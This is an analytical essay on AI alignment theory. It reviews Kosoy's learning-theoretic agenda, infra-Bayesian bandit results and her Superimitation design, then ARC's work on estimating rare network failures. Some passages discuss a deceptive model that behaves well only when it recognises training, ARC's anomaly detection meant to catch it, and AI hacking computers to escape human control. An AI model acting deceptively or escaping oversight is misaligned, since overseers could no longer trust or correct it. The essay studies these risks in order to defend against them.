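Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. AIXI updates these weights with each observation and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The five problems on Kosoy's 2023 list are all things AIXI lacks or gets wrong.

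One problem is limited computation. Some of AIXI's programs never finish running, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so nobody could run AIXI even on an ideal computer. Limiting the programs' running time makes the agent computable, but usually still far too slow. Efficient learners do exist for some small worlds, such as Markov decision processes with few states, where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. But these worlds are too simple to describe reality, their learners usually don't favour simple explanations, and the guarantees assume that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy told Petillo that she hopes to find a "frugal universal prior", a set of weighted hypotheses rich enough for the real world that an agent could still learn efficiently. It might exploit the fact that most things are made of parts.

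The next problem is how to guarantee good results in the actual environment. AIXI does as well as possible on average over all the worlds it considers, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the real one. Learning theorists therefore look for a limit on an agent's regret that holds for every world in some class. Regret is the reward the agent loses over time compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Our ancestors survived by gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants can design rockets, and Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some such guarantee.

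Traps make this kind of guarantee impossible for AIXI. For example, an agent might face two buttons, one leading permanently to a good state and the other to a bad one. If nothing indicates which is which, no agent can guarantee low regret in both possible worlds, because the first press can't be undone.

Even without traps, an agent may have little to learn and still take a very long time to learn it. Suppose it earns a reward only after entering a password of 20 binary digits, and must start again after each wrong attempt. There are 2²⁰ passwords, or about a million, so it needs on average about half a million attempts, or ten million key presses. Yet the password is only 20 bits of information, and an agent that knew it could reach any state from any other in about 20 steps. A regret bound based only on the amount to be learned and the distance between states would be far too low.

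The third obstacle to a guarantee is nonrealizability, which means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses a learner can represent. An efficient agent can usually consider only worlds it could simulate, but the real world contains other agents as complicated as the agent itself. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified and has the agent prepare for the worst case there.

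Her remaining three problems are about what an agent values and how it fits into the world. AIXI's goals concern only its own observations, but people also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. AIXI could score each series of observations by the average number of malaria sufferers in all the universes that fit it, but a good average doesn't guarantee a good result in the actual universe. If goals concerned only observations, a human and a robot with different senses would also have goals about different things, so nobody could say what it would mean for their goals to agree.

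Kosoy calls the fourth problem "Cartesian privilege". AIXI looks for the shortest program that predicts its own observations, whereas physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields. Equations for the colours at each point on someone's retina would be far more complicated. AIXI therefore gives its own point of view a special place in the universe. If Alice and Bob both reason like AIXI and Alice is much more influential, she has more reason than Bob to think that someone is simulating the world for her benefit. They can live in the same world, start from the same formal rules and end up with very different beliefs. An AI that reasoned like this might not share its user's picture of reality.

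The fifth problem is how to recognise agents in the world and work out what they want. An AI would have to do this with people to learn their values. Looking for a goal that an agent's behaviour serves well is not enough, because any behaviour perfectly serves a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. By this reasoning, a stone would count as a perfect agent with the goal of lying still. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from arguments of this kind that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a goal, but Kosoy disagrees.

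### From the theory to a working AI

Kosoy also proposes a design for an aligned AI, which she calls Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would regard its user as one of the computations the universe is running. It would search for computations that behave like agents, identify the user among them by the user's causal connection to the AI, and infer the user's values. Because it would examine the whole computation, it could consider the user's thoughts as well as their behaviour.

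In 2023 this proposal was still informal, and Kosoy gave it second priority until the foundations were much further along. She planned to reach "fairly good solutions" to the five problems, and perhaps to others that emerged on the way, then turn the proposal into a rigorous toy model and gradually replace its unrealistic assumptions. The next stage would be a model that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years to get the AI working. A real system would come only after further work.

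Kosoy uses the hundred years to illustrate what "conceivably" means, not as a forecast. The plan gives no durations, and its first stage has no sharp end, because the list of problems may grow and "fairly good" is a matter of judgement.

### What Kosoy has said about time

In the 2023 article, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress had been pretty good for the hours spent and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole agenda, but most of the work still lay ahead.

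Kosoy doesn't say how many years it will take to finish the work in this article, her interview with Petillo, her 2026 roadmap or her request for funding. The closest she comes to giving a date is the article's farewell, "See you all in 2028", which has a footnote that reads "I hope...". The two overviews appeared in 2018 and 2023, so she probably meant that the next was due after another five years.

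Kosoy's remark that most of the work lay ahead implies a rough earliest finish date. If five years of work had completed less than half of the agenda, finishing it at the same pace would take until at least 2028, and possibly much longer. She planned to go faster by recruiting more people, so this date applies only to the old pace and is not her prediction.

She was more definite about how much time there was. In December 2023 she told Petillo that dangerous AI was still "multiple decades" away, and that people who expected AGI within ten years were a little extreme. She said a solution in five years would be better than one in ten or twenty, but not which to expect. She also thought efforts to delay AI would only provide more time, and that theory was the most important way to use it. Later that month, *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (Kosoy, 2023) described a "conservative metastrategy" that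 begins by stopping, as far as possible, all other work on making AI more capable.

In the same interview, Kosoy said people should expect AI systems to give one warning, hacking computers and escaping human control, only very shortly before it is too late. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a warning. Either dangerous AI is much closer than she thought in 2023, or the warning comes earlier than she expected.

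Kosoy had already written, in a comment online by April 2026, that researchers might have to make their theories of alignment applicable "quite soon" unless the campaign to pause AI was massively successful. She had preferred to leave the parts of a theory that would help people build agents until last, because they could be dangerous, but she now thought there might not be time for that.

Some of her smaller forecasts can be checked. She told Petillo in December 2023 that she hoped to publish a paper on one type of bandit problem "very soon", and it appeared the following May. Around the end of 2024 she announced two more papers, one on learners that may give several answers and one on regret, and both came out in 2025. So Kosoy can predict fairly well when a nearly finished paper will appear, but this is little help in estimating how long it will take to solve a problem for which nobody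 yet has the right mathematics.

The latest roadmap again gives only the order of the work. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) is the first of at least three planned papers on efficient algorithms for predicting sequences. In her post announcing it, Kosoy called the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of her agenda and of agent foundations in general. She planned to extend the results first to more powerful descriptions of patterns, then to agents that act under uncertainty, then to agents that reason about their own thinking, and finally to her theory of agents as part of the physical world. At that point, she wrote, the road to a full solution of technical alignment would be open.

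### The attempt to scale up

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she would put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers in the coming years. This is the easiest of her larger plans to check. She had already begun in April 2022, when she advertised for a mathematician. That September she announced a prize and a fast track into alignment research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an organisation in Israel where she directs AI research. In October 2023 she advertised a place for students of the agenda in the MATS programme. She has since posted recorded lectures on the agenda and on learning theory, and offered further mentoring in 2025 and 2026.

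Kosoy told Petillo that war had postponed an internship programme in Israel, and that she had not got around to setting up a group of experimenters to work closely with her.

Kosoy now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, where her thesis research is the same as her work for CORAL. Her funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is undated but was online by March 2026. It lists two team members, Kosoy and Alex Appel, who publishes online as Diffractor. She asked for enough money to employ a third researcher for about a year.

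CORAL's work had cost about $400,000 in the preceding year. The money came from the British research agency ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. The request for a third researcher, posted on the funding site Manifund, raised nothing. Kosoy may have found money elsewhere, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists her project as closed, while many others in the same programme are still active.

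### Can more people speed it up?

Soares had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, any newcomer able to lead research follows a new idea of their own instead of speeding up an existing programme. Assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might make a leading researcher twice as fast, but if every approach takes 30 years, starting more of them does not bring the first success any closer. Soares had tried several ways of getting researchers to stack, and all had failed. He named Kosoy as someone whose work did not overlap with that of other leading researchers, but thought Appel might be speeding her up.

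Kosoy replied that her agenda was different because it had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. Some of the later work supports her, since several people extended her programme rather than starting rival ones. Appel was the first author of the 2025 paper on regret, and Gergely Szűcs applied her theory to quantum mechanics. Hanna Gabor, one of her MATS scholars, wrote about an approach to bargaining between agents that did not exist when Kosoy published her list. By the end of 2024, Kosoy considered it the most promising direction for situations with several agents. Another scholar, Ali Cataltepe, worked on how to account for a program's running time.

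Three years after Kosoy announced the plan to scale up, CORAL's team was just Kosoy and the collaborator Soares had already noticed. She is the sole author of the 2026 paper that she considers the first major advance on efficient learning. At the end of 2024 she still described the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck. The funding request lists the most likely ways for the project to fail, including not finding a suitable person and hiring someone who turns out not to be skilled enough. If few people can do the work even when someone else has defined the problems, Soares may be right about the pace, but for a different reason than the one he gave.

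Kosoy's reply also applies better within a stage of her plan than between stages. Several people can study traps, bargaining and efficient learning at once, but they can't make a proposal realistic before they have the theory it depends on. Both the 2023 plan and the 2026 roadmap put much of the work in sequence. If half of the remaining work has to be done in sequence, unlimited recruits could at most halve the time.

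## The learning-theoretic agenda: results set against the 2023 list of directions

Kosoy put no dates on the 18 research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, but she described a few of them precisely enough to check against later results. The two clearest belong to infra-Bayesianism, her decision theory for learners whose hypotheses are all at least slightly wrong. Direction 3.2 was to find a general measure of how hard it is for them to learn, and direction 3.3 was to determine how much computation they need. Kosoy and her collaborators completed the first in 2025 and part of the second in October 2026.

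### Learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner can become certain of something false if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. The real coin is fair. After 100 flips and 50 heads, the learner puts the odds in favour of the 30% coin at about 800,000 to 1, and more data makes it more confident. It will bet $2 on tails to win $1, and lose an average of 50 cents a flip.

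The remedy here is to add a fair coin to the list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that this kind of remedy can fail when the world contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class *H*. A strategy that does well against everything in *H* may not itself be in *H*. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Adding her strategy to *H* changes which strategies do well against everything in *H*, so the problem can return. Finding a natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem. The known solutions give all the players the same idealised oracle, which amounts to designing them together.

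Learning theorists usually deal with nonrealizability by dropping the assumption that any hypothesis is true and asking only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. This works for simple prediction, though it often takes an impossible amount of computation. For agents whose actions affect what happens next, it usually takes far too much data.

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that some hypothesis is true, but lets hypotheses be vague. "On every flip, the chance of heads is between 30% and 80%" is true of the fair coin, and also of a coin whose bias keeps changing within that range. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it handles, but the robot can only narrow down what the people around it might do, especially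 since they may react to its earlier actions.

Formally, a hypothesis *h* assigns to each action *x* a credal set *h*(*x*). This is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, where "convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The agent has no probabilities for the members of the set. It judges each action by its worst-case value, and the value of the hypothesis is the best of these:

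*v*(*x*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *h*(*x*), of the expected reward under *P*

*V* = the maximum of *v*(*x*) over all actions *x*

### A choice between two arms

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between slot machines, called arms. Suppose each pull pays $1 or nothing. Arm A pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. In each round the learner picks an arm, and then an adversary picks the probability from that arm's interval.

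The worst-case value of A is 0.4 and that of B is 0.5, so an infra-Bayesian agent pulls B, and *V* = 0.5. A Bayesian agent that considered every probability in each interval equally likely would expect 0.65 from A and 0.55 from B. It would therefore pull A, and the adversary could limit its expected payoff to 0.4.

Regret over *T* rounds is the difference between *T* × *V* and the learner's expected total reward. After 1,000 rounds the benchmark is $500. An agent that always pulls A may earn only $400, which gives a regret of $100. One that always pulls B can expect at least $500, so its regret is zero or negative. If A would have paid with probability 0.9 all along, the second agent has missed several hundred dollars, but this does not count as regret because the learner is compared with someone who knows both intervals but not what the adversary will do. The best policy in hindsight would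 be too demanding a benchmark. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of each episode.

This agent has nothing to learn, because it already knows the intervals. In a robust bandit, the learner has several hypotheses and must find out which to rely on. Suppose that under a second hypothesis, A pays with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, which would raise *V* to 0.7. The learner can begin by pulling A. If A pays only 50 times in the first 100 pulls, the second hypothesis is almost certainly false, since chance rarely moves an average over 100 pulls by more than 0.1, and the learner should switch to B. If A keeps paying at least 70% of the time, the learner may never discover which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, because it is already earning at least the 0.7 per pull guaranteed under the second hypothesis.

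An infra-Bayesian learner is therefore less cautious than its worst-case rule suggests. As Appel and Kosoy point out, several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. But it does not benefit when the environment is favourable in a way that none of its hypotheses describes.

### From a regret bound to an efficient learner

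Kosoy first analysed these problems, then called imprecise bandits, in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In the main class she studied, each hypothesis is a set of equations linking the arm to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose anything the equations allow. She proved that a learner can keep its regret over *T* rounds to about √*T*. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round therefore falls from 0.01 after 10,000 rounds to 0.001 after a million. No learner can improve on this rate in general, because it is already the best possible for ordinary linear bandits, which have no adversary.

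A shorter version by Kosoy (2025), also called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that July, eight months after she submitted it. Most forum posts in this field never get this kind of outside review. But the proof doesn't account for how much computation the learner needs, so the result reached only the second step on the scale of delivery.

The post *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* says there was no efficient algorithm because nobody had got around to finding one, and that the problem was probably not very difficult. It presents the work as a test, on a toy model, of whether infra-Bayesian learners need impossible amounts of data. In that model they did not, but the post leaves open whether linear models will have any part in the final theory.

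Direction 3.2 was to find an infra-Bayesian version of the "eluder dimension", which measures how long a learner can keep being surprised when learning a class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy instead adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a newer measure that Kosoy considers even better. Suppose a learner picks its actions at random, in fixed proportions. Some hypotheses predict nearly the same observations as its current beliefs, so the learner can't rule them out from the data and needs to do well under all of them. The coefficient is roughly the learner's worst regret under any of these hypotheses, when it chooses the proportions that make this regret smallest. If the coefficient is large, then whatever proportions the learner chooses, it may do badly without seeing data that would show why.

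The credal set "between 30% and 80%" can produce anything that "exactly 50%" can, but the reverse is false, so Appel and Kosoy measure the distance between hypotheses in one direction only. Their learner forms beliefs from the data using a method modelled on a prediction market. Kosoy sees a link here with logical induction, and hopes the link will lead to a single account of uncertainty about computations.

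The upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but they are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows more slowly than some power of *T* below 1. For robust linear bandits, the new bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas the old one grew quadratically.

The framework also covers agents that move between states during an episode. For *T* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, the regret bound improves from about *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3) to about *H*√(*S*³*AT*). But with 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the new bound is smaller only after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm isn't efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time one exists.

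### What Kosoy and Pathak proved

Kosoy and Pathak worked on direction 3.3, on computation. They solved a special case in which the arms are points in one ball, the outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. The balls can have any dimension. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations in the arm and the average outcome. The case excludes hypotheses whose solutions come close to only touching the edge of the ball of outcomes.

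Their learner keeps an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently believes possible. It starts small, so the learner knows of few bad outcomes and is optimistic about every arm. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the learner does the following:

1. It picks the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. (If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it tries that one first.)
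2. It pulls this arm *n* times and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least about what it expected, and its regret for these *n* rounds is at most about √*n*.
4. If the average lies outside, the learner may have lost something on every one of the *n* pulls, but it stretches the ellipsoid to include the new point.

Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, so there can be at most about log *n* stretches. Total regret is therefore about *n* log *n* + *T*/√*n*. Choosing *n* = *T*^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of about *T*^(2/3).

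The better algorithm recalculates the average after every pull instead of waiting for *n* pulls, and it stops as soon as the evidence is surprising enough. This reduces regret to about √*T*, or roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the researchers' accumulated notes. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the weaker bound mostly themselves.

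Choosing the arm takes the most computation in both algorithms, since it requires finding the largest of many minimum values. Kosoy and Pathak use a standard duality argument to turn each minimum into a maximum. That leaves a single maximisation, which in the simpler algorithm has nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. An existing method solves such problems in polynomial time, to whatever accuracy the learner needs, so this result reaches the third step on the scale.

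Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Three such changes are replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities), letting the arms fill a general shape with flat faces, and allowing slightly more complicated equations. In all three cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm under a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

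The guess that nobody had got around to the problem was therefore half right. Someone did solve a version of it, but closely related versions are intractable, including the one for the simplex, an obvious case to want solved. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so a learner might still handle typical ones efficiently, but the agenda's goal is guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak call the work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment would need.

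### The first experiments

In May 2026, fifteen people in a mentored research programme, none of them from Kosoy's team, published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They built it for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states to move between, and it uses no neural network.

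If the agent simply recalculated its worst case after each observation, it might abandon a good plan, because ruling out some possibilities can change the worst case. It therefore stores with each distribution a number recording what the plan would have earned in the possibilities ruled out. When the agent has only one distribution, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and in four test problems it then made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

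One experiment closely resembles the example of the two arms. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process sets these probabilities afresh each time. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, while a Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior pulls the first and may average only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues gave each of their Bayesian agents a prior that put all its weight on one extreme combination of the two probabilities, and they concede that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. They also warn that these results are not meant to show meaningful learning, and their infra-Bayesian agent would never switch to the first arm even if that arm kept paying more.

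Their second experiment was Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box always holds $1. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking the closed box alone earns 10*α* on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*α*, so the first is better when *α* is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. They had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn here either.

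The third experiment did involve learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that rewards more often also occasionally deducts 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, and instead prepares for the worse case.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
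|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent easily beats a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong and ties with one whose prior is right, but its caution greatly lowers its score when the world is usually safe. The comparison is skewed in its favour, because the losing Bayesian's prior had to be wrong by a factor of 99. The reported figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses about 9.6 points on average in a risky world, while avoiding that arm in a safe world, where it is the better one, loses 0.4. At those rates, even a Bayesian who put the chance of a risky world at just 5% would have had reason to avoid the arm.

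The experiments add evidence that the update rule runs as intended on small problems. The agent's good worst-case performance is unsurprising, since it was built to maximise its worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, meaning that losses may keep growing in proportion to time. The √*T* guarantees apply to other algorithms, which nobody has reported testing in this way.

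### The rest of the list

Kosoy's group finished direction 3.2 about two years after the list was published, and a partial answer to 3.3 came after three and a half. Appel and Kosoy also did much of direction 3.1, which was to find results about agents that move between states. These three directions were among the most clearly stated on the list. The table compares them with other main directions, using Kosoy's later notes on the article and her review of progress at the end of 2024.

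| Direction (number in the 2023 list) | What Kosoy wanted | What has appeared since | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional languages (1) | A way to describe a complicated world from its parts so that planning and learning stay cheap | Work on running time in one candidate language; an unfinished draft on another; efficient sequence prediction in 2026 | Efficient algorithm, for predicting sequences only |
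| Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning (3) | Regret bounds beyond bandits, a measure of difficulty, and an analysis of computational cost | The theory of Appel and Kosoy; the learner and hardness results of Kosoy and Pathak | Efficient algorithm, in one special case |
| Traps (7 and 8) | Good approximate plans, and safe exploration, where some mistakes are permanent | No result in Kosoy's review | None |
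| Metacognitive agents (6) | Agents that run programs to learn about computations, and use this to reason better | Short notes and a recorded talk, with a full analysis still pending | Definition, in part |
| Measuring agency (17) | A score for how agent-like a system is, and a proof that it reveals the system's goals | The main conjecture about goals proved false as stated | Definition |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism (18) | A theory of agents that gives no observer a privileged place | An application to quantum mechanics; a proposed repair of its worst flaw | Definition |

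The flaw in physicalism was a rule, which Kosoy herself called bizarre, that an agent could not count the running of a computation as bad. An AI based on the theory would therefore have had to ignore a person's wish that some computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain, not run. Kosoy now thinks she has a satisfactory solution.

Other researchers had already done some of the work. A model that Kosoy proposed under direction 9 was already known by another name, and she hadn't known of a major advance on direction 11 by Foster and colleagues, which she and Appel later built on. She had warned readers that these parts of the list might overlook existing results. The overlap is encouraging in one way, because mainstream learning theorists are solving some of the agenda's problems for their own reasons. But progress has been greatest where the agenda is closest to ordinary learning theory,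 and least on traps, goals and physicalism, which the proposed alignment method needs most.

### Physicalist Superimitation, step by step

That method is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but more effectively. In outline, the AI does the following for every hypothesis it has about the universe:

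1. It works out which computations the universe is running, and which of them are agents.
2. It looks for the user among these agents. When the AI is first switched on, it is in a room with the user, who reads its screen while it watches through a camera. Each therefore affects the other quickly and directly, as no other agent does.
3. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user, or more than one.
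4. It infers the user's goals from the user's program as it was before the AI had any influence. The AI then has nothing to gain from changing what the user wants.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the goals of the user it identified in each one. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs, and these possible users bargain over the policy.

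The first step depends on a measure of agency, which also deals with the problem that a stone counts as a perfect agent if its goal is to lie still. The measure is based on a goal and a set of prior beliefs that make sense of a system's behaviour. The score is how well the behaviour serves the goal, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. A goal that rewards only one exact pattern of behaviour takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour itself, so it does not produce a positive score. A short goal that explains a lot of complicated behaviour scores highly.

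Kosoy would call the AI aligned if it maximised the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI may know more than the user, but it should have started from similar assumptions. Otherwise it might come to believe something the user would never have accepted, for example that the world is a simulation whose operators will reward certain acts.

She conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will end up with similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence. Agents like AIXI don't, because each treats its own point of view as special. Suppose Alice and Bob are both physicalists, and someone simulates the world for Alice's benefit. If Alice watches Bob closely, the simulation must include a simulated Bob, so Bob has as much reason as Alice to think he is in it.

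Most of the parts still lack a theorem or an algorithm:

- No theorem shows that the measure of agency recovers a real person's goals. The conjecture that failed was about perfect agents, and people are imperfect. Kosoy noted that errors in the inferred goals could cancel out whatever the AI gains by being more capable.
- Physicalism defines which computations a universe is running, but there is no practical algorithm for finding them.
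- The method for picking out the user is an informal idea about cause and effect.
- The explanation of how the AI would outperform the user relies on metacognitive agents, whose theory is unfinished.
- The conjecture about shared beliefs is informal and has no proof. It also isn't clear that a human user is a physicalist agent, as the argument requires.
- No learning algorithm approximates the whole procedure. Kosoy expected even to begin describing one only after substantial further progress on the foundations.

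### How far this is from a trained network

Critics can fairly object that none of this applies to existing AI systems. None of the results in the table involves a trained neural network, which would be the fourth step on the scale. Kosoy thinks it plausible that networks such as transformers already learn roughly as her theory of efficient learning should describe. She gave work on that link low priority, partly because many academics were doing it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

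She replies that, as in cryptography, a proof shows people which assumptions to check, and they can draw on fields such as physics and cognitive science to check them. She adds that a theory is useful even without calculations, just as the concepts of heat, work and temperature help engineers think more clearly about engines.

The first part of this reply describes what a finished theory would provide. In cryptography, the assumptions concern protocols that people run, and researchers have spent decades trying to break them. Kosoy and Pathak's learner assumes that outcomes lie in a ball, that averages obey linear equations, and that the solutions stay a certain distance from the edge. Nobody has said what these assumptions would correspond to in a language model, so they can't yet be checked there. Until a theorem covers something closer to a real design, her reply is a good reason to do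 the research, but it does not narrow the gap between the theory and real systems.

The negative results already apply more widely, because a proof of NP-hardness covers every algorithm, including a neural network. Assuming that P and NP differ, people could reject, without examining the system, a company's claim that its system would efficiently achieve low regret in every problem of one of these hard kinds. They could also ask what further assumption would make a weaker claim true. This is a small use of the theory, but it doesn't depend on finishing the other directions.

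## Two theory programmes closer to practice: ARC and developmental interpretability

Two other mathematical programmes start from neural networks, which Kosoy's results do not yet cover. One is ARC's, and the other, developmental interpretability, is mainly the work of Timaeus, a research group that launched in October 2023. Neither is agent foundations in the strict sense, because neither tries to define an agent, a goal or a belief. They are still a useful comparison because their researchers also hope that theory will make powerful AI safe, but can test their ideas on networks as they go. Timaeus also set itself checkpoints only months away.

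### How ARC hopes to predict a network's behaviour

Developers usually estimate how often a network fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This doesn't help much with catastrophes so rare that none turns up in testing. ARC wants to work out the failure rate from the network's structure instead.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example in which a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers can tell from the structure of the network and the detector that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three rates and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating each rate takes about a million runs, or three million in all, whereas someone counting catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. But if the researchers misread the structure and the three conditions always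 occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than their estimate.

Real networks have far more complicated structure, and an explanation of it may be as long as the network itself. ARC doesn't expect people to follow the explanation. An algorithm would read it and estimate the network's average output. ARC's central conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm make this estimate at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

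The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and the network outputs 1 every time, but the explanation suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC's algorithm should output 100/2ⁿ until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. ARC wants this rule because a deceptive model might behave well on every input tried. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its main conjecture has not quite completed the first step on the scale of delivery.

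### From anomaly detection to random networks

When ARC advertised for theoretical researchers in June 2023, its theory team had three permanent members. They were trying to formalise the rough arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof, and they hoped to use the result for anomaly detection. Christiano explained the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October. If a model behaves well in training only because it recognises that it is being trained, a correct explanation of its good behaviour would have to include that reason, even if no human could read the explanation. If the reason did not hold for a new input, researchers could raise an alarm even though the model's output still looked harmless.

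One commenter on the job advertisement complained that ARC's main paper hardly explained why its open problems were worth solving. Christiano called this a reasonable opinion. He was fairly convinced that the methods would be useful, and thought the main technical risk was that ARC would fail to find them. On the podcast he called the project "kind of crazily ambitious" and gave it a 10–20% chance of achieving "the whole dream", with a higher chance of useful partial results, but he gave no date. He said almost all the daily work was about cases much simpler than even small neural networks.

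ARC later conceded that before it adopted the matching sampling principle, it had no particular benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. The principle required them to compete with sampling, which ARC could check by proof or experiment. The change also led ARC to study simpler networks. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work by current and former ARC researchers, in which methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling. The team then turned to untrained networks with random weights.

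For these networks ARC uses cumulant propagation, a method it introduced in 2022, which calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complicated correlations from those of the layer before. For example, a unit might add three times one input to four times another, and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take roughly 85,000 runs. In later layers the distributions are only approximately normal, so the algorithm also has to track how they deviate.

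ARC published the results in May 2026 in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For a network of fixed depth with *n* units in each layer, the best algorithm needs about 1/*n* as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, if *n* is large and the required accuracy is high. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage was greater for rare events. *N* samples reveal almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in *N*, but with the same amount of computation, ARC's algorithms sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than 1 in *N* to within 30%. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimized them for real hardware, and their performance worsens more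 than sampling's as networks get deeper.

This completes the third step on the scale, but only for untrained networks. Training creates specific, complicated correlations that the algorithm ignores. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on a very limited case, a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. ARC has since announced a contest, with prizes of at least $100,000, for better algorithms on random networks.

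### What ARC's plan still needs

In 2026 ARC published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of its whole plan, for which he names five ingredients. Researchers would watch a network as it trains, turn each new piece of structure into advice for an estimator, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that probability.

| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
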